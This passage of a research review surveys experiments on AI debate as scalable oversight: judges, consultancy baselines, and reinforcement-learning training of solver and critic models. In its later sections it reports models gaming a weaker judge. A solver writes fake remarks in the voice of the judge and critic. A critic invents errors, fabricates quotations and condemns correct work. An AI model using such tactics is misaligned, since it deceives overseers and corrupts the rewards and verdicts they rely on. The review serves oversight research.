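These results seem to conflict with ChatEval, where different roles helped. This may be partly because ChatEval compares two answers, so a persona that is harsh on both does little damage, whereas harshness directly lowers the score of a single essay. But that doesn't explain why the ranking of the essays also got worse. ChatEval's gain also amounted to only a few questions. In both studies, giving both panel members the same role left the average result close to or below that of a single judge.

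### Matching human ratings and improving on them

All of these graders are evaluated by how well they agree with people who read the text without help. That standard is sensible for a chatbot's advice on stress, since the advice is good largely if people find it useful. It is much less suitable for oversight debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for questions that people judge wrongly or can't judge at all on their own.

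Suppose human raters choose the better of two answers in 80 out of 100 cases. If judges are scored by how often they agree with the raters, a judge that is always right will score 80%, and one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters will score 100%. A debating panel therefore lowers its score when it catches an error that the raters missed.

Agreement between human and model judges can also hide biases they share. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-Bench data and found that longer answers won more often with both human raters and GPT-4. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) distinguishes grading fluent text, where a good judge matches human preferences, from checking whether an AI agent has used its software tools correctly, where a verdict can be objectively wrong.

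The designs also differ from the 2018 proposal in the judge's role. In ChatEval, each persona both argues and gives a verdict. No less capable listener has to decide between them, so the results don't show whether the arguments would help such a listener. CourtEval has a separate grader, but the grader reads and scores the text before the arguments begin.

A side experiment by Zheng and colleagues came closer to the 2018 idea. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. But most of the questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether these changes would have corrected mistakes or introduced them.

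## Testing whether debate helps a weaker judge

Starting in 2022, researchers tested oversight debate with judges who were less informed or less capable than the debaters, and compared the judges' verdicts with an answer key. The debaters were people or prompted models, and researchers did not train the models by rewarding them for winning. The experiments therefore show whether debate informs a judge, but only indirectly whether it would make debaters honest.

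### What to compare a debate with

As in the experiments with handwritten digits, a judge who does better after a debate than alone might have done as well with a single adviser. To measure how much the opponent helps, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions, but nobody opposes the expert. The consultant has the same access to the story as a debater and twice as much space per round, so the judge can get as much text as in a debate.

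The researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. This makes the two answers equally likely in advance, as in a debate. It also imitates the worst case of training on human approval, where the model has learned only to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

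But forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods can make the comparison too easy for debate. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right exactly half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

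In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. This is a fairer test of whether an opponent improves accuracy with today's models, but a judge can score well without checking anything. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answers to a sample of GSM8K problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be equally accurate without supervising it at all. Assigned consultancy is therefore more informative about dishonest experts, and open consultancy about experts who are usually right.

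### Two null results in 2022

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers each argued for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters and chose supporting quotations. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers.

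The workers saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. The team suggested that the arguments may not have helped because the writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other's argument.

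In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added replies to those arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes per judgment. Without arguments or replies, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With both, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly. When the team gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

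The judges in both experiments were short of time, but they could search the story themselves, and the comparison group also had the quotations. The results therefore suggest that one or two rounds of argument add little to evidence the judge already has. They are less informative about a judge who depends on the debaters for that evidence.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues made the judge depend on the debaters by hiding the story. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software verified. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and everyone took turns debating and judging. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

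The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who continued twice and ended 90% sure of the correct answer would score about −0.25. If the judge had been 90% sure of the wrong answer, the score would have been about −3.4. This scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

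The table shows how often the judges, who were all people, were right.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancy, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The team developed consultancy in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, so the participants and their experience differed somewhat between the two, which weakens the comparison.

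Debate did not help judges when GPT-4 argued the cases, apparently because GPT-4 lied so badly as a consultant that an opponent could add little protection. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while a dishonest GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were wrong more often, 26% of the time, when GPT-4 was honest. GPT-4 was also a poor debater and often repeated quotations it had already used.

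The human judges' mistakes fit the idea that skilled opponents matter. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled consultants to make the first problem worse and more skilled debaters to reduce the second. But greater skill would also help dishonest debaters, and the team acknowledges that its participants may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

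In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used models as all the debaters and consultants, and both people and models as judges. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, and the judge could again see only verified quotations from the story. By design, the model judges lacked the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters.

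| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

This is the strongest early result for debate. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed more than half of the gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the text.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story either, selected the one it rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Debaters assigned the true answer had an advantage, which grew with their skill. Selecting arguments this way is a mild version of the pressure that training would apply, so these results are encouraging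 for the 2018 argument.

Hiding the story from the judge still makes the test unusually favourable to debate. The judge can settle a dispute by reading a quotation that neither side can fake, so the setup satisfies one of the main premises of the 2018 argument by design. The debaters also supply facts the judge has no other way to learn. A supervisor of advanced AI may instead have all the relevant information but lack the skill to use it.

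### Judges who can see the question in full

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations. It used nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered maths, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, and for these the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying ability judged.

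Debate did better than assigned consultancy overall. When the article was hidden, it also did better than the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

On the text questions with nothing hidden, the comparison between debate and the judge answering alone depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate, probably because it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.
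- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. It was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability for debate to bridge.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate gave little or no benefit to the middle two judges, which they consider the most relevant to supervision. One possible reason is that developers train models extensively to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. The team suggests that a little training as judges might help, and testing models after such training would be a fairer test of the method. Using three rounds instead of one had no significant effect, and neither did choosing the most persuasive of four arguments.

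They also looked at what happens when one side argues for the answer it believes, by selecting the existing sessions in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. In these sessions, the consultant's answer was correct on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

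That trade can improve supervision even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees is 84% accurate, but rewards wrong answers as much as right ones. A judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is only about 75% accurate, but rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, which gives the model an incentive to answer correctly.

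### What assigned positions can show

The 2018 proposal's rules never forced a debater to lie, but in the experiments by Michael, Khan and Kenton, one side in each debate had to defend an answer that the researchers knew to be false.

When one debater is assigned the true answer and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy is also the share of debates that the truthful side wins. This is the probability p in the small game described earlier, where honesty is the better strategy if p is above one half. For the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, p was about 0.88. If p stayed the same during training, a debater that knew the right answer and could choose its side would do best by defending that answer.

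The experiments can't show that p would stay the same if debaters were trained to debate, because they could learn lies that work on a particular judge, including obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues add that developers had already trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers and so raised p. The experiments also never let a debater choose between being honest and lying, so they don't show which it would learn to do.

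Accuracy is harder to interpret when there is only one speaker, because it depends on how often that speaker argues for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose the agent score difference, which measures how much more a speaker earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the speaker argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the speaker argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero and the speaker gains nothing from honesty.

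If two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge hears the same pair of arguments whichever side each debater takes. The judge's probabilities for the true and false answers then add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 1.39. Researchers can use this measure to compare debate, consultancy and a judge working alone on one scale.

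In a small test on 100 GSM8K questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave calculators to the speakers but not to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Debate had the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than both the judge alone and a single unopposed argument with no questions from the judge, so talking with the consultant may have made this judge easier to mislead. That finding is tentative because the test used only one judge model and one kind of question. The measure also relies on models lying convincingly when a researcher tells them to, so it shares the main weakness of assigned positions.

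### A critic that can agree

In their 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text and the forced lies. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right and argues for that view. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

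The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Both have automatic checks, which the researchers used to score the judge's labels.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who always gives the same verdict can still score well on plain accuracy. F1, which Chen and colleagues also used, is low if a judge misses many incorrect solutions or wrongly flags many correct ones. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for recognising correct solutions.

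For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 82% for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%. A judge who approves 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the incorrect ones is 80% accurate, only ten points better, but its macro-F1 is 76%.

The table gives the results for the five pairings. "Checking" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own verification instead of just summarizing what the others said.

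| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
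| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. When the team gave the judge a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points but was still significant, so the overall range is about 7 to 16 points. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it do worse in consultancy, making debate look better by comparison. This is a reason to treat the exact sizes with caution.

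When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That share fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. If the labels are used as rewards, accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a right one.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success in detail. A program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, where each point's subtree is the point itself and everything that branches from it. The proposer's program accepted some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out that a tree with n points has a minimum total of 2n − 1, and gave three points with a total of 3 as a counterexample. The judge worked out that the minimum for three points was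 5, traced the counterexample through the program, and rejected the program.

The critic needed only one objection that the judge could check, much as Bob does in the 2018 argument. In another case, with the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge didn't compare the objection with the code, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

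Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold for debate to help:

- The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution.
- The judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check, not as testimony to summarize.

Both conditions hold for the three pairings that gained and fail for the two that didn't. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying solutions. The debater in every pairing was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for a gain.

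The explanation is plausible, especially the first condition, because a critic who knows no more than the judge can add little. But there are only five pairings, and the two conditions always hold or fail together, so we can't tell from the data whether failing one would be enough to remove the benefit. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, and they include both pairings tested on logic. A useful next test would pair a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks what it is told.

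The later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score with the full debate. In the pairings where debate helped, the two verdicts agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a shorter procedure (answer, critique, judgment) may be enough for labelling answers, though rebuttals could still be useful in training.

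This fits Kenton and colleagues' earlier findings on the number of rounds, but it may not be a problem for the theory behind debate. Under the 2018 analogy, extra turns should help only on questions that a single statement and reply can't settle. A counterexample to a program settles the matter almost at once. For a scientific proposal or a long legal argument, the first objection may be hard to assess, and nobody has shown that replies would be useless there.

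### Judges with prior beliefs, and models in place of people

The judges of the hidden-story debates had no opinion about the answer beforehand, so those studies couldn't test whether people favour what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgments in both groups, but it helped the sceptics less, even though they most needed correction. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy also increased the confidence of judges who were wrong and stayed wrong more often than debate did.

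Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and models as judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in each pair over three rounds. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. About half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose a statement, read one session and chose again.

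In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results don't establish that debate was better than consultancy. The final accuracies differ by only about nine points, and with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, and people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% if they guess again.

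The size of the effect is clearer from two other groups, who read a debate before discussing it. After reading but before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so people were still wrong about two times in five after reading a debate. Taking a vote among several people, as Irving and colleagues had proposed for biased judges, raised accuracy to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more.

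The model judges gave less consistent results. The team tested them without instructions about what to believe and with instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before / after debate | Assigned belief: before / after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% / 79.0% | 52.3% / 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% / 90.4% | 51.5% / 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% / 84.9% | 53.8% / 60.9% |
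| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% / 91.3% | 50.3% / 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% / 96.0% | 52.5% / 53.8% |

Three of the gains are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's with no assigned belief, and GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with an assigned belief. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title. Some weaker judges did much worse after reading the debates. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

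Part of the difference between people and models comes from what they knew at the start. The people were close to guessing, while the models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. Unlike a person who has never heard the truth, a model told to believe something false still has the correct information. Its instructions were both to keep to its assigned view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of their results may reflect how models handle this conflict instead of how they revise beliefs.

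When research uses models as stand-ins for people, the choice of model can therefore decide the result. A researcher who had tested only GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief would have concluded that debate helps, one who had tested only Gemma would have concluded that it does serious harm, and neither would have learned much about human judges. Khan and colleagues used models that started near chance, as people do on a story they haven't read, and debate worked better than consultancy for both people and models. Even so, people judging the debates were 12 points more accurate than the models.

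Model judges are still useful for finding promising debate rules cheaply, but a claim that debate helps people must be tested with people. If developers plan to use a model as the judge, tests with that model give direct evidence about their planned system, and the model's failures count against that system even if people would have judged better.

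## Training models to win debates

Prompted models can help a judge decide more accurately, but they aren't rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, and OpenAI's hopes for debate depended on agents being "properly trained". To test the incentive to win, researchers have to let rewards for winning change how the debaters behave.

Training can make a rare debating tactic common. Suppose a model uses a certain misleading argument in one debate out of a thousand, and the argument nearly always fools the judge. It would barely affect the results of a test run before training. But if each round of training doubled the odds that the model used the argument, after ten rounds it would appear in about half of debates. Training could also make honest, easily checked explanations more common, if those won debates.

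Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, write that the prompts and initial weights determine how the debaters behave at first, while the order of turns and the judge's criteria shape the behaviour that training can settle into. They suspect that the effect of the prompts may fade with enough training, so an experiment that only prompts models mostly studies their initial behaviour.

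### First attempts with hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early design based on self-play. The design also trains the judge, using questions whose answers the researchers know. The judge evaluates the whole exchange instead of one disputed point. Radhakrishnan expected this to make debates less brittle but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle.

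Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. They used direct preference optimization, which they adapted to debates with several turns. This method adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred output in each pair relatively more likely. They measured a debater's skill by having it debate versions of itself from other stages of training.

They also trained the judge to be calibrated, so that its confidence would match how often it was right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that the model judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might be. With the calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

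This suggests that training debaters to win can help a judge who lacks the text. But both projects assigned the debaters' positions, so training couldn't teach them to choose the true answer.

### Selecting the best of many arguments

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment used a less intensive way to see what the payoffs would favour. For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model read each pair and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The team then worked out which solutions a proposer would choose if it were rewarded for a high score and its critic for a low one.

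A made-up example with two solutions shows why the critic's choice might matter. The table gives the judge's probability that each solution is right.

| Solution | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | After critique 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

If the critic picks a critique at random, the proposer earns slightly more on average with the wrong solution. If the critic always picks the most damaging critique, the proposer earns 0.60 with the correct solution and 0.30 with the wrong one.

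The players in the study are less selective than this. A best-of-ten player draws ten options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With a pool of 50 options, its chance of drawing the best one is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%.

The main experiment used 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better than debate.

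Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. This is somewhat discouraging, because the 2018 argument was that an opponent helps by looking for the objection most likely to win. But the estimates were noisy, and Arcadia Alignment considers the question open. The questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too mild, for a better critic to matter. The method can also select only from arguments that the untrained model already produces, and it treats each question separately, so it would miss a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others.

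### A critic that learns to condemn everything

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A proposer solved competition maths problems, a critic attacked the solutions, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each solution was valid. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply, but the critic spoke last.

The proposer became more accurate than one trained with the same judge and no critic, though less accurate than one trained with the answer key. Meanwhile, the judge got worse. After the first 50 steps of training in the longer version, it rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. The critic also learned to say at first that a solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

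Accuracy may have kept rising because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so correct attempts earn 0.075 more than that on average and wrong ones earn 0.075 less. Training would still favour correct solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them. But such a judge would not be much help to someone who needed its verdicts, for example to decide whether to use an answer.

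The results come from a single random seed, and the team worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it could already classify solutions almost perfectly, and all the versions reached similar accuracy. The false critiques still appeared, but more slowly.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, since the critic always speaks last and earns a reward only when the judge rejects a solution. They suggest penalizing the critic if the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether changes like these would make debate robust or just lead to subtler failures.

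### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the fullest test of the incentive so far. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the rewards.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Each can reason privately first. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice earns r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob earns 1 − r.

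The problems resemble those of the AIME competition. On the half held out for testing, the judge solves 66.7% on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge by a modest margin.

The team compared debate with a baseline that has no critic and with training on the answer key:

| Who gives the reward | Is there a critic? | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
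|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | No | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge | Yes | 4 | 74.7% |
| The answer key | No | 1 | 77.3% |

The answer key gives a rough ceiling on what a judge's rewards could achieve. Before rounding, the ceiling is 4.67 points above the baseline and debate is 2.11 points above it, so debate closes about 45% of the gap (2.11 ÷ 4.67). That is about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems than the baseline.

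The 45% is quite uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. Debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap if its true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, or about 66% if the ceiling were at the bottom of its interval instead. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

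After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell, while debate's stayed close to its highest level. This difference matters more in practice than peak accuracy. For a developer with no answer key, a method that can run too long without losing accuracy would be valuable even if its peak were no higher.

The judge's reliability followed a similar pattern, falling steadily during training without a critic but staying stable for much longer with one. The team measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.58. If Alice then becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions but reject only 3 wrong ones. It would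 then accept 96 solutions instead of 80, but the coefficient would fall to 0.24.

### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

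In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunchtime, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight away and be typed first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she wrote remarks for the judge praising her logic and for Bob finding no flaws, although Bob took no part in this version.

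Alice behaved differently when a critic could object. In one debate, she had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She calculated a lower limit for part of it and assumed that this part could reach the limit. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that it couldn't, and the judge checked his objection and rejected her answer. In another, Alice was right and Bob accused her of contradicting herself, but the judge checked her algebra and sided with her. Late in training, she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but unlike the baseline, she didn't start impersonating the judge.

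### Rewards that override instructions

Bob's reward overrode the "Honest Broker" prompt. The team also tested a prompt that told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training she tried to comply, but she did not always hide what she was doing. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions.

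This also happened without a critic when the judge was at full strength, because the judge was good enough on its own for correct answers to earn more reward. The test was also fairly mild, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to overcome than a deceptive habit learned in training. Kenton and colleagues left testing such habits for future work.

When Bob was told to mislead a weaker judge, however, he kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. This happened because Bob earns reward for persuading the judge that Alice is wrong when she is right, which is also what his prompt tells him to do. Following the prompt loses him reward only when Alice is wrong, because he then has to defend her.

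Even with ordinary instructions, the payoffs encourage honesty from Alice but not from Bob. At the peak in the main experiment, her answer is correct on about three-quarters of the problems, and on those Bob can earn more only by misleading the judge. Under the 2018 rules, he could have given the same answer as Alice, but here agreeing with her only gives her more of the votes.

### How the critic fooled the judge

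In the first experiments, which had no word limits, Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. His critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented such one-sided results in most cases, although with 150 words Bob used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

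This makes their result easier to reconcile with that of Wells and colleagues. In both experiments, the critic earned a reward for attacking every solution and learned to do so. The word limit and the stronger judge may have kept the DeepMind critic's bad objections from succeeding more often. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model in the earlier experiment had nearly mastered its maths problems before training began. But a word limit also restricts honest critics, and some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

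Next, the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. The judge had the question and Alice's solution and could have checked these claims, but Bob easily swayed it. The 2018 argument relies on a judge to settle narrow points like these, which needed little more than careful reading.

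Letting Alice reply helped this judge considerably. The judge stayed reliable for longer, and Alice's accuracy nearly reached its level in debates before the normal judge. However, she also used capitals, bold text and accusations in her replies. Adding a reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

Another experiment suggests that persuading the judge is harder than recognizing correct solutions. The team froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

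### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train together with Alice, because a preliminary version with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a prompted critic was enough.

The explanation may be that some tricks work on many questions. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the rewards from the answer key carried over much less well to new problems, while the judge's rewards carried over almost as well as before. Learning to convince a judge seems to generalize more easily than learning mathematics, probably because the judge makes the same mistakes on many questions. If Alice discovers one of these weaknesses during training, an untrained critic won't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's method can't detect this, because it selects the best arguments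 for each question separately.

This explanation is my best guess, because neither team tested it directly. The DeepMind paper gives few details about the untrained critics, which may have failed for some other reason.

### Did debate only slow the hacking down?

The learning rate determines how much each training step changes a model's weights. Kenton and colleagues set it four times lower for debate than for the baseline because training two players is less stable. Training Bob also used roughly half of each batch, which left fewer examples for training Alice to solve problems.

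These differences could delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques had no effect on it. In the baseline, impersonation reached 90% after 30% of the training run. If a learning rate four times lower made learning four times slower, Alice would need 120% of the run to reach the same point, so the run would end first. Training her on fewer examples could delay impersonation further. Learning doesn't slow down so simply, but the delay could still be large enough to matter.

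The paper doesn't control for this. It gives the lower rate as one reason debate took longer to peak, but describes no baseline at that rate.

Several findings suggest that slower training isn't the whole explanation. Debate's peak accuracy was about two points higher than the baseline's, whereas slowing the baseline down should only delay its peak. But the difference is small, and a lower learning rate can sometimes improve a model's final performance, so this doesn't settle the question. Debate's accuracy also stayed level after about 40% of training. That would be surprising if Alice were heading for the same collapse as the baseline, though a very slow decline could look flat for a while.

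In the experiments with the weakened judge, debates with a critique and a reply from Alice kept the judge reliable for longer than debates with only a critique. But each of the three turns got about a third of the training, so Alice's opening solution was trained less than in the two-turn debates. Slower training could have contributed to this result too.

I think the critic probably reduces reward hacking, because it changed both which arguments worked and when the hacking appeared. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the delay is due to the critic. A simple control would be to train the baseline at the lower learning rate and with half as many examples. The team could also compare the judge's reliability at equal levels of solver accuracy, instead of after equal numbers of training steps.

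### Maths as a test of oversight

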